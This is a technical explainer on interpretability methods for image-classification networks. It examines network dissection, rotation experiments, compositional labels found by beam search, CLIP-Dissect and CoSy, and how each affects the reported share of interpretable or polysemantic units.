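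The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transposed matrix $Q^T$ undoes it. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then

$$g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer gives exactly the same answers as the original.

Bau and colleagues found that the rotated channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. MIT CSAIL's dissections of this network after longer training found 61 to 64 matched concepts, so the rotated layer probably had around 12 or 13. The share of channels with a label may have fallen by a different amount. Matching 12 concepts takes at least 12 channels, or 5% of the layer. If the rotated channels repeated labels as often as the units did early in training, the share would be about 14%. It would stay at 39% only if about eight channels matched each concept.

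Dissection may undercount the concepts that rotated channels match, because it checks only a channel's highest values. AlexNet sets negative activations to zero, a step called ReLU, so a unit's lowest values are all zeros. A rotated channel also takes negative values, and its lowest values might track a concept. Checking both ends could at most double the average number of matched concepts, because reversing the sign of every weight in a random rotation gives another, equally likely rotation. The rotated channels would still match at least 60% fewer concepts than the units.

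Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The number of matched concepts declined as the rotation grew. We can calculate how much of each unit remains at each stage. A random rotation in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, by angles spread about evenly between 0° and 180°, and $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by the fraction $\alpha$ of its angle. The original unit's weight in its own rotated channel is the average cosine of these angles, which is about $\sin(\pi\alpha)/(\pi\alpha)$:

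| Rotation $\alpha$ | Weight of the original unit | Its share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 1 | about 0 | under 1% |

A small rotation leaves each direction close to its original unit, so if the matches depend on the units, we should expect the number of matches to fall gradually as the rotation increases.

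The result held when Zhou and colleagues repeated the complete rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number of matched concepts dropped substantially in both networks. The drop was larger for the Places365 network, which the researchers attribute to its having more matched concepts before rotation.

They also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet trained on Places365 up to pool5, the layer that condenses conv5's output, and retrained the layers above it from new random weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The upper layers therefore hardly benefit from having concepts lined up with units, and we can't infer a network's share of labelled units from its accuracy.

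Zhou and colleagues compared the best units for five concepts with the best rotated channels for the same concepts. For most concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top pictures. For heads, the rotated channel's top pictures also looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Someone who saw only the top pictures would have missed this difference, which helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw none.

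### The advantage depends on the layer

Training favours single units even though the next layer can undo a rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) traces this preference to ReLU, which treats each unit separately. Suppose two units have the values 3 and −1 before ReLU. Swapping them, or doubling one of them, has the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU. Adding them gives 2 before ReLU but 3 after it. The values 2 and 0 add up to 2 either way, so no fixed correction can turn the sum before ReLU into the sum after it.

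Godfrey and colleagues prove that reordering units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only invertible linear changes that a later layer's weights can undo after ReLU. The unit axes are special because they are the only finite set of directions that these changes map onto one another. Without ReLU, any invertible mixture of the units would work as well as the units themselves, so the theory predicts that units would lose their advantage.

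A small experiment on a five-layer network supports the mathematics. Godfrey and colleagues changed the values just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. A random rotation lowered accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling did. In the AlexNet retraining, the rotation came after ReLU and barely lowered accuracy.

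They then repeated the dissection experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, with the same activation quantile and cutoff as in 2017. Two were versions of ResNet-50, which consists of residual blocks, groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. The standard version applies ReLU after this addition. Godfrey and colleagues trained the other version without that ReLU, and it still reached 76.1% accuracy. The third network was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no ReLU at this point. They charted the fraction of interpretable units, which is closer to the labelled share than the count of concepts in the AlexNet experiment:

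| Layer | Effect of rotation on the fraction |
|---|---|
| Block output, standard ResNet-50 | Falls |
| Block output, ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | Stays about the same |
| Block output, ConvNeXt | Rises |
| Inside the residual blocks, both ResNet-50s | Tends to rise |

The AlexNet result also holds in the standard ResNet-50, which is much deeper and uses batch normalization, which Bau and colleagues had suspected mixes the units. The result for the version without the final ReLU fits the theory. This is also the best-controlled comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. But the theory predicts only that units lose their advantage, so it doesn't explain why random directions did better than units in ConvNeXt and inside the blocks.

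The networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer matches, so removing it didn't simply make every direction as interpretable as a unit had been. In such layers, the share of units that match a concept is little evidence about individual units, because random mixtures of units would have matched at least as often.

### Better than random, but not necessarily best

In the rotation results, units in some ReLU layers match the listed concepts more often than random directions do. This is also evidence against the idea that the list is so long that any direction would match a concept on it.

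Experiments that remove units provide separate evidence that units are special, and they need no concept list or cutoff. Freiesleben calls for such experiments, objecting that dissection doesn't reveal whether a network would work differently without a given unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares erasing single units with erasing random directions. To erase a random direction, the researchers rotated a layer, set one rotated channel to zero and rotated the layer back. Erasing a single unit reduced accuracy on the most affected class more than erasing a random direction did. The difference in accuracy over all classes was small. Units therefore seem to be specialised, but mostly in ways that matter to a few classes.

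Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, with a typical cosine of 1/16. Suppose the best detector for "car" were an equal mixture of two units. Each unit would have a cosine of 0.71 with that mixture and would easily outscore nearly all random directions. The rotation experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which a single unit is the best detector.

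Directions that researchers learn from the activations, rather than draw at random, can score very well without being single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports 407 interpretable detectors among 512 learned directions in a ResNet-18, or 79%, at the same cutoff of 0.04. That is about twice the share of units in the AlexNet layer, but the network and the evaluation pictures differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of learning directions. The detectors match 269 concepts, and the mix is unusual, with 165 scenes and only 66 objects.

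A unit can also beat random directions while responding to more than one concept. For example, a unit that responds equally to cars and waterfalls has half of its active region on cars, which is usually enough to pass the cutoff. A rotation spreads that response over 256 channels and mixes it with the responses of every other unit, so the original unit will probably still detect cars better than the rotated channels do. A layer made entirely of such units could lose most of its labels under rotation, as AlexNet's conv5 did.

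## What happens when a label may combine several concepts?

Nearly every unit gets a label when labels can combine concepts. Mu and Andreas list the scores of the first 40 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Of these, 26 (65%) score above the 0.04 cutoff with one concept per label, and 38 (95%) do with up to three. Some of those 38 respond to things as different as bookcases and fire stations, so such a label is not evidence that a unit stands for one thing.

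### Building a formula

A compositional explanation is a label that joins concepts from the list with AND, OR and NOT. Such labels are useful because a unit may respond to something that the list has no word for but that several listed concepts can describe together. The score is still the IoU, now computed between the unit's region and a region built from those of several concepts. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones.

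Mu and Andreas worked with the 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours found in Broden's ADE pictures. About 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts are possible, if different orders count separately, which is far too many to score. They therefore used beam search, which builds formulas step by step and drops most candidates along the way:

1. Score every single concept, as network dissection does, and keep the ten best.
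2. Join each of the ten with every other concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 longer formulas.
3. Score these too, keep the ten best formulas found so far, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", for example, with an IoU of 0.05. With three concepts, the formula becomes "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and the IoU rises to 0.12. At length 10, the formula also includes tennis courts, badminton courts and several parts of baseball grounds, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17. Mu and Andreas recognised from these longer formulas that the unit was one for sports fields in general.

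Keeping ten candidates matters because the best single concept is not always part of the best combination. For unit 23, the best single concept is "kitchen", but the best three-concept formula is "youth hostel OR stove OR galley".

### More labels, and more distinct ones

The average best IoU over all 512 units rises 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Mu and Andreas saw little further gain beyond ten concepts. The table's average for three concepts comes from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), which used the same kind of network and pictures.

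| Maximum number of concepts | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | 0.059 | 0.08 | 0.099 |
| First 40 units that pass 0.04 | 26 | 38 | 38 |
| Share of the 40 | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Labels that occur only once | 42% | 97% | 100% |

If the first 40 units are typical of the layer, the share with a single-concept label is probably between 50% and 78%. That is higher than the 39% for the Places205 AlexNet, but this test, unlike AlexNet's, uses only pictures from ADE and has no textures in its list of concepts. Most of the 26 labels are also for scenes, such as "corridor" or "vineyard", compared with only 5 of AlexNet's 99.

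The last row is a percentage of the different labels, not of the units. With single concepts, each label applies to 2.6 units on average, so the layer has about 196 different labels. Only about 80 units have a label that no other unit shares, and "pool table" is the best label for 15 units. With labels of length 10, no two units share a label.

Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are more specialised than network dissection makes them look. That must be right for some units, but much of the increase would happen even if the units were no more specialised. Three units share the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub", and two others have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two different labels, although all five units may be responding to the same bathrooms. Because there are billions of possible formulas, tiny differences between units are enough to give each unit its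 own formula.

### Why longer formulas always score at least as high

Raising the limit on formula length, like lengthening the list of concepts, can't lower the best score, because the shorter formulas remain available. The search keeps the best formula found so far, so it doesn't lose a good short one while trying longer ones. Some of the "length 10" formulas have only six concepts, because nothing the search tried to add raised the score.

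How much does a concept have to contribute before the search adds it? Let $t$ be the current IoU. Suppose OR brings in new pixels, of which $h$ lie inside the unit's region and $m$ outside it. The $h$ pixels join the overlap, and only the $m$ pixels enlarge the union, so the score rises exactly when

$$\frac{h}{m} > t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{h}{h+m} > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept to the label raises the score if the unit is active on more than 4.8% of the pixels the concept adds. This is about ten times the unit's average rate of 0.5%, so an unrelated concept that covers many pictures will rarely qualify, but a rare one might. For example, if a scene has only ten pictures and the unit happens to be active on slightly more than half of one of them, adding the scene raises the score very slightly. The threshold also rises with the score, which helps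 to explain why the gains level off.

A new concept can meet this condition even if it is unrelated to the old ones. The unit with an IoU of 0.11 for "car", for example, is active on 5,000 pixels, 1,500 of them among the 10,000 that show cars. If it is also active on 1,200 of the 8,000 pixels that show waterfalls, then "car OR waterfall" has an overlap of 2,700 and a union of 20,300. The IoU rises to 0.13 because the unit is polysemantic.

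Conversely, excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the score if the unit is active on less than $t/(1+t)$ of the removed pixels. For unit 106, whose score was somewhere between 0.12 and 0.17 when the search excluded football fields, that limit is 11% to 15%. The search would still exclude football fields if the unit were active on a tenth of the removed pixels, 20 times its average rate. So "AND NOT football field" shows only that the unit responds less to football fields than to the other sports grounds in the formula, not that it ignores them.

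### What the 0.04 cutoff still means

Bau and colleagues chose the IoU cutoff of 0.04 for single concepts, and it is a much weaker condition for formulas. For example, a unit might have an IoU of 0.02 with each of three unrelated concepts that each cover 0.1% of the pixels. Each concept alone falls well short of the cutoff, but joined with OR, they score 0.046 and pass.

Mu and Andreas gave short captions to the 40 listed units, and at least 13 of the captions say "polysemantic". Seven of these 13 units pass the cutoff when the label has one concept, and 11 pass when it combines three. Unit 13, for instance, scores 0.035 with "islet", which is below the cutoff, but reaches 0.070 with "islet OR cavern OR canopy".

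The seven polysemantic units that pass with a single concept make up about a quarter of the 26 units that network dissection would label, while at least 6 of the 14 unlabelled units are polysemantic. With so few units, the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is too small for the cutoff to work as a filter for single-concept units.

The size of the gain doesn't separate the two kinds of unit either. Going from one concept to three raises the average IoU by a similar proportion for both, from about 0.05 to 0.07 for the 13 polysemantic units and from about 0.07 to 0.10 for the units with closely related concepts. Unit 3, which responds to screens, goes from 0.094 with "auditorium" to 0.230 with a formula of length 10 that consists largely of places with a stage or a screen. A large gain shows that one concept was not enough to describe a unit, but not whether the added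 concepts are related.

A higher-scoring description is not always a better one. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", which scores 0.045. When allowed three concepts, the search selects "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058, but Mu and Andreas captioned the unit "red things".

La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. They found that a label with one concept covers on average 14% of the unit's active region and a label with three covers 15%, which still leaves about 85% of the region outside the label. The share of the label's pixels on which the unit is active rises from 15% to 18%.

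### Is there a random baseline?

Mu and Andreas don't report a baseline showing how much of the increase to 0.099 an arbitrary direction in the layer could achieve. They didn't run the search on random mixtures of units or on an untrained network, and they scored each formula on the same pictures used to choose it. A simple way to remove the part of the gain that comes from luck would be to choose each formula on half of the pictures and score it on the other half.

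La Rosa and colleagues provide the closest thing to a baseline. They applied a similar search to untrained networks, and it kept returning the same few labels, mostly unions of common colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". Random weights evidently don't produce formulas like the one for sports fields, which is reassuring. But they describe these labels without giving their scores, so we can't subtract a chance level from the trained network's average. They also searched several ranges of activation, not only the top 0.5%.

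Other evidence suggests that the formulas capture something real. Mu and Andreas measured how often the ResNet-18 classifies the scene correctly when a given unit is active. This accuracy tends to be higher for units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31, and the correlation grows with the length of the formula. If the additional concepts only fitted noise, we would expect the correlation to stay the same or shrink. It is modest, however, and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units.

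Mu and Andreas also used formulas to make the network misclassify images. One unit that contributes to the class "clean room" has a formula that includes ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other networks trained on the same photographs did not make this mistake, so the mixture of clean rooms and igloos seems to be specific to the ResNet-18. This is good evidence that at least one polysemantic unit affects the network's answers, though they picked the examples and some work only at certain sizes and positions.

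### Where the 31% comes from

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the 512 units, each together with its length-10 formula. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they respond to at least some unrelated concepts.

| Verdict | Example | Units | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related words | Towers | 50 | 39% |
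| Unrelated words, common visual pattern | Vertical rails | 28 | 22% |
| Narrower version of a concept | Water that is not blue | 10 | 8% |
| Unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | Bookcases and fire stations | 40 | 31% |

The 95% interval for 40 out of 128, which accounts only for sampling error, is 24% to 40%. Because the sample is a quarter of the layer, the interval for this layer is slightly narrower, about 25% to 39%, or 127 to 197 of its units. This range doesn't apply to other layers or networks, which Mu and Andreas did not inspect.

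The judgement itself is a larger source of doubt. For 28 of the meaningful units, the words in the formula have no obvious connection. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and someone has to notice in the pictures that all three have vertical rails. A person who missed the rails would have called the unit polysemantic. If all 28 had been called polysemantic, the polysemantic share would be 53%. The reported share could also be too high, since some of the 40 units called polysemantic may respond to a pattern that nobody spotted.

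Some of the captions show that these judgements can be close. Unit 36, whose formula includes boats, lighthouses, a cannon and a roller coaster, counts as meaningful because these are "complex white structures", while unit 10, which responds to highways, cultivated fields and mountain roads, counts as polysemantic. Another person could easily reverse both verdicts. Mu and Andreas do not report how often two people agreed. La Rosa and colleagues, who later made the same kind of judgement about another 128 units, call it subjective and treat their numbers only as an indication.

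Classifying units as either polysemantic or not also hides differences of degree. Unit 31 counts as polysemantic, with the caption "pool tables/others", but "pool table" alone gives it an IoU of 0.106, and the rest of the formula adds only 0.020. For unit 16, the best single concept reaches 0.031, and the full formula, which includes windmills, fire escapes and several kinds of indoor sports hall, reaches 0.112. Unit 31 is therefore close to being a pool-table detector, while no single concept describes unit 16 well. The 31% figure may also be too low, because the formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations, and a unit may respond more weakly to unrelated concepts.

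The complementary figure depends just as much on what counts as a single concept. It is 69% if a shared visual pattern is enough, but 47% (60 of the 128 units) if the label must combine related words or narrow one listed concept. Even the 47% includes formulas such as "sink OR toilet OR bathtub", which lists three different objects found in the same kind of room.

### How often the search misses the best formula

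Beam search can't return to a formula it has dropped, so it may miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin measured how often this happens by writing a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a partial formula once its highest possible score falls below the guaranteed score of another. On Broden, with up to three concepts, it estimated the IoU of about 128 million candidates per unit but computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. The search took 96 minutes per unit, compared with 99 for ordinary beam search.

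They compared it with a beam search that keeps five formulas at each step:

| | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a different formula | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Their average IoU, beam search | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Their average IoU, optimal search | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

In some of these cases the two formulas have the same score and differ only in how they connect the concepts. If we leave those cases out, the beam search found a formula that scores lower than the optimal one for roughly 7% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161. Correcting the search's mistakes would raise the average IoU across all the units of a layer by less than 0.001, so they can't account for the low scores. "Optimal" here assumes that each concept occurs only once and that the formula grows by one concept at a time, which rules out forms such as "(A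 AND B) OR (C AND D)".

The mistakes matter more for anyone who reads the formulas, because the optimal formula usually contains different concepts. In one case where the concepts stayed the same, "(table OR sink) AND white" became "(white AND table) OR sink", and the IoU rose from 0.036 to 0.040. The first formula describes a unit for white furniture and fittings, while the second describes a unit for white tables and for sinks of any colour, which sounds more polysemantic.

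Two formulas can cover the same pixels but suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The pictures contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so they can't test this. The optimal search applied the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the pictures.

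For ResNet-18, where the beam search was wrong least often, such errors would probably change only a few of the 128 verdicts. Mu and Andreas also kept ten formulas at each step, which should make errors rarer, but they searched for formulas of up to ten concepts, which gives the search more chances to go wrong. Nobody has compared the two searches on formulas that long.

### Formulas from any list of words

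Even a search guaranteed to find the best label depends on the words it can use. In their open-vocabulary work, La Rosa and Gilpin found that only 56% of their labels for a ResNet-18's strongest activations matched the labels based on human-drawn outlines, and they investigated why.

For 12% of all the concepts, the two methods disagreed about how finely to name things, as with "mountain" and "hill". For another 17%, they chose concepts that appear together in more than half of the relevant pictures. The remaining disagreements, 19% of the concepts, involve concepts that seldom or never appear together. La Rosa and Gilpin think that in many of these cases the unit responds to a visual pattern missing from the list of concepts, so each method assigns listed objects that happen to show that pattern.

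As with the vertical rails, when the vocabulary has no word for a pattern, the formula lists objects with little in common and the unit looks polysemantic. Words such as "shop" are easy to add, but La Rosa and Gilpin note that current segmentation models outline patterns poorly. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect missing words, which today's open-vocabulary models can only partly supply.

The limit of three concepts can also make a unit look simpler than it is. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a unit in their bird classifier with the full list of bird terms, then with only species, shapes and colours, and then with only body parts. The full list gave the highest score, but the shorter lists showed that the unit responds to certain species and coloured birds, and also to specific parts of those birds. A concept with a weaker match drops out when three others score better, so a unit with a short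 formula of related words may respond to other concepts too.

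## What share do CLIP-Dissect and later language-based methods report?

CLIP-Dissect, which matches units with words instead of outlined regions, classifies 69.7% of the units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 77.8% of those in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as interpretable. Network dissection labels 39% of the conv5 units in the Places205 AlexNet. CLIP-Dissect's higher shares depend on a lenient cutoff, and a somewhat stricter one lowers the share in a ResNet-50 to about 42%.

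### From outlines to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, set out to label units without outlined pictures or a fixed vocabulary. They use CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and the two lists are similar if the text suits the picture. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every probing image against every word on a list. The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words, and the images can be any collection.
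2. The program shows the same images to the network under study and records each unit's mean activation over its map.
3. For each unit, the program takes the 100 images with the highest mean activation and picks the word that fits them best.

The measure of fit is called SoftWPMI, for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. For each image $x$, CLIP's scores become probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ that add up to 1 over all words $t$ on the list. If $x_1$ to $x_{100}$ are the top images of unit $k$, in order, the fit of word $t$ is

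$$E_k(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{100} \bigl[\,1 - w_i + w_i\, p(t \mid x_i)\,\bigr]$$

The weight $w_i$ is an assumed probability that image $i$ really shows what the unit responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The score then compares this fit with the average fit of the same word over all $n$ units in the layer:

$$\text{score}(t, k) = \log E_k(t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_j(t)$$

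The score is high if the word suits this unit's top images better than it suits those of a typical unit in the layer. Without the second term, a vague word that suits almost any picture could score highest for every unit.

Unlike the IoU, this score does not depend on where in the picture the unit is active. Oikarinen and Weng call this the method's main limitation and give examples from the first layer of a ResNet-152. One unit is labeled "zebra" but probably detects stripes, and another is labeled "underwater" but probably detects something like blue. CLIP-Dissect entirely fails to identify a unit for white backgrounds. If the objects in a picture are outlined, a program can at least check whether the "zebra" unit is active on the zebra or on a striped sofa beside it.

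### What a score measures

The product in the formula looks like a demand that the word fit all 100 images, but in practice it works more like a sum. With 20,000 words, the average word has a probability of 0.00005. Even a word that CLIP scores 0.2 higher than the average word, a large lead for CLIP, gets only about 0.0004. This is small compared with $1 - w_i$, which runs from 0.002 to 0.03, so

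$$\log\bigl[1 - w_i + w_i\, p\bigr] \approx \log(1 - w_i) + \frac{w_i}{1 - w_i}\, p$$

The first term is the same for every word and every unit, so it cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of the word's probabilities, in which the first image counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth. A unit whose top images alternate between cars and waterfalls would therefore score about half as high for "car" as one whose top images are all cars. If the all-car unit scored 0.40, the mixed one would score about 0.20 and still pass the cutoff of 0.16.

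That cutoff is low. Since $e^{0.16}$ is 1.17, a unit passes if its best word fits it only 17% better, by this measure, than the word fits the layer's average unit.

Because each unit is compared with its layer, its score also depends on the other units, which is not true of IoU. If all units had the same top images, every score would be zero and no unit would count as interpretable, even if all the images showed grass. The effect is small in less extreme cases. If a tenth of the units responded to grass, their scores would be about a tenth lower than if only one did.

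The length of the word list also affects the scores, because the probabilities of all the words sum to 1. On a list of 1,000 words, the average word would have 20 times the probability it has on a list of 20,000, and scores would generally be higher. The cutoff of 0.16 is therefore specific to the longer list.

### Two evaluators and 500 units

Oikarinen and Weng based the cutoff on ratings. They drew 500 random units, 50 from each of five layers in both the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50. Two evaluators saw the ten most activating images for each unit and judged whether the label matched them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units and directly opposite answers for only 2.4%.

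They then chose the lowest cutoff at which the units above it would average at least 0.75. This target largely determines the share. With a target of 0.655, every unit could have passed.

The units at or below the cutoff still averaged 0.5257, slightly better than "maybe". If the rated sample is a guide, most of the 22% to 30% of units that CLIP-Dissect counts as uninterpretable therefore have labels of some use. Not all units above the cutoff have good labels either, since an average of 0.75 could come from three clear matches for every clear failure.

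These averages also reveal how many of the rated units passed. If $f$ is the fraction above the cutoff,

$$0.75 f + 0.5257\,(1 - f) = 0.655, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{0.1293}{0.2243} \approx 0.58$$

About 58% of the 500 sampled units passed, well below the published 69.7% and 77.8%. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way.

One possible reason is that the sample gives each layer equal weight, while the networks have far more units in their late layers. The evaluators' average ratings allow a test:

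| | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 | Equal weights | Weighted by units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, units | 64 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | | |
| ResNet-18, rating | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 | 0.636 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-50, units | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | | |
| ResNet-50, rating | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.662 |

Weighting each layer by its number of units lowers both averages, because the small first layer has the best labels. If units above and below the cutoff had the same average ratings in every layer, the weighted averages would imply shares of 42% for the ResNet-18 and 61% for the ResNet-50, a wider gap than without the weighting.

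Equal sampling could explain the gap only if many more units passed in the late layers than the ratings suggest. For example, pass rates of 84% in layer3 and layer4 and 40% in the earlier layers would roughly reproduce both the 58% and the average of the two published shares. But the evaluators rated the labels in layer3 and layer4 lower (0.61 on average) than those in the first three layers (0.69). With pass rates like these, more units would pass the same cutoff in the layers with worse labels, so the score would not be comparable between layers.

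The figure 0.5257 may also be a copying error, since it appears elsewhere in the paper as the result of an unrelated test. If the units below the cutoff averaged about 0.39 instead, the sample would match the published shares. But the printed figure is possible. Ratings of this kind would average 0.5257 if 214 units with a total score of 112.5 fell below the cutoff, and the 286 units (57%) above it would then average 0.752. A difference in layers could also explain the mismatch, since Oikarinen and Weng don't say which layers their two shares cover.

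They later repeated the ratings with paid online workers, who rated the labels of up to 200 units per layer from 1 to 5. The labels averaged 3.57, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random from the list. With each layer weighted equally, the ResNet-18's labels scored slightly higher than the ResNet-50's, at 3.60 against 3.53, although the ResNet-50 has the larger share of interpretable units.

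### A different cutoff on the same kind of network

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers and, for comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the list of 20,000 words and probed the networks with ImageNet's validation images and Broden. Because scores depend on the words and images, they replaced the fixed cutoff with each layer's mean score.

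In the ResNet-50, the mean score averaged 0.21 over the five layers, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between layers. At these cutoffs, 1,649 of 3,904 units (42%) kept their label. The settings may not match Oikarinen and Weng's exactly, but the comparison suggests that raising the cutoff from 0.16 to around 0.21 removes almost half of the labelled units. The variation between layers also makes it more plausible that a fixed cutoff of 0.16 is stricter in some layers than in others.

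In the transformers, an average of 309 to 331 of the 768 units per layer kept their label, or 40% to 43%. These percentages are a poor measure of how many units match a concept, because a mean cutoff splits most sets of scores into two groups of roughly similar size. A layer of excellent detectors and a layer of poor ones could both end up with about 42%. The cutoff makes sense for Dorszewski and colleagues' purpose, since they wanted similar numbers of labelled units in order to compare the kinds of concepts in different layers. In the supervised transformer, "green" is the label of 19 units in the first layer, while most labels in late layers occur only once or twice.

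### Checking labels where the answer is known

The correct label for an output unit is the name of the class it was trained to recognise, whereas the correct label for a hidden unit is unknown. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used output units to compare CLIP-Dissect with network dissection on the Places365 ResNet-18. Broden contains the names of 267 of the 365 classes, so both methods could choose the correct names for those units from the same list, using the same pictures. CLIP-Dissect named 155 of the 267 units correctly (58%) and network dissection named 117 (44%), even though only network dissection had access to Broden's human labels.

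Both methods would probably miss fewer classes if near misses counted. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose class names are mostly missing from Broden, Oikarinen and Weng instead measured how similar each label is in meaning to the class name, using a language model that gives identical texts a similarity of 1:

| Word list | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
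| 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| ImageNet's class names | 0.975 |

Longer lists of common words give better labels, but a list that contains the right names improves them far more. Broden's 1,197 concepts give labels as good as those from 3,000 common words. Network dissection scores only 0.295, though it also used different pictures.

CLIP-Dissect's accuracy also depends on the probing images. With the class names as the concept list, it labels 95% of the ImageNet output units correctly using ImageNet's validation images, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures. CIFAR-100 has no dogs, but CLIP-Dissect still identified 46 of 118 dog-breed units with it. Network dissection can't do this, because a concept that never appears in the pictures always has an IoU of zero.

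A method that labels output units accurately may still label hidden units poorly. Training pushes each output unit towards one named class, but a hidden unit may respond to several things or to a pattern that has no name.

The labels of hidden units can also change between runs. According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the most frequent CLIP-Dissect label for a unit appeared in only 51% to 67% of repeated runs, depending on the network. One unit's label varied between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" as the number of probing images changed. A switch between "python" and "reptiles" is harmless, but a switch to "sculpture" would change what we think the unit detects.

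### Testing labels with generated pictures

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels with a text-to-image model instead of asking people. The model generates pictures of the label, and *CoSy* compares the unit's activations on them with those on ordinary control pictures. The main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a random control picture. A label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5, and a perfect label should score 1.

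For 50 random units near the end of each of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's labels had average scores between 0.78 and 0.95, so most of its labels in these late layers are clearly related to what the unit responds to. Labels from MILAN, which trains a network to write free-form descriptions of units, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. In a ResNet-18, all the methods tested scored lower in earlier layers, whereas Oikarinen and Weng's evaluators rated the first layer's labels the best. This may be partly because text-to-image models struggle to draw abstract labels such as "white objects".

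A unit with an AUC of 0.95 for one concept can still respond to many other pictures. If the control set contains 50,000 pictures, on average 2,500 of them activate the unit more than a generated picture does. A polysemantic unit can score even higher. Suppose a unit responds equally to cars and waterfalls, each of which appears in 1% of the control pictures, and to nothing else. Its AUC for generated pictures of cars would be about 0.99.

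Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this weakness systematically. They took concepts that describe units well and corrupted the concept labels on the pictures. One test removed half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other added as many false labels as there were true ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

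| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the top images | 99% of units | 0% |
| AUC as used in *CoSy* | 53% | 100% |
| SoftWPMI's simpler version, WPMI | 96% | 59% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Checking a label against only a unit's top images can't reveal that the label is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all of its top images as well as "dog" does. The 0.16 cutoff is based on this kind of rating, so the 70% to 78% may include units whose labels are much broader than what the units detect.

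The AUC has the opposite problem, because it often fails to detect that a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues count a label as too narrow if it names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. They acknowledge that this insensitivity is useful with generated pictures, because the control pictures may contain unmarked examples of the concept. But it makes CoSy's high scores poor evidence that a unit has only one concept.

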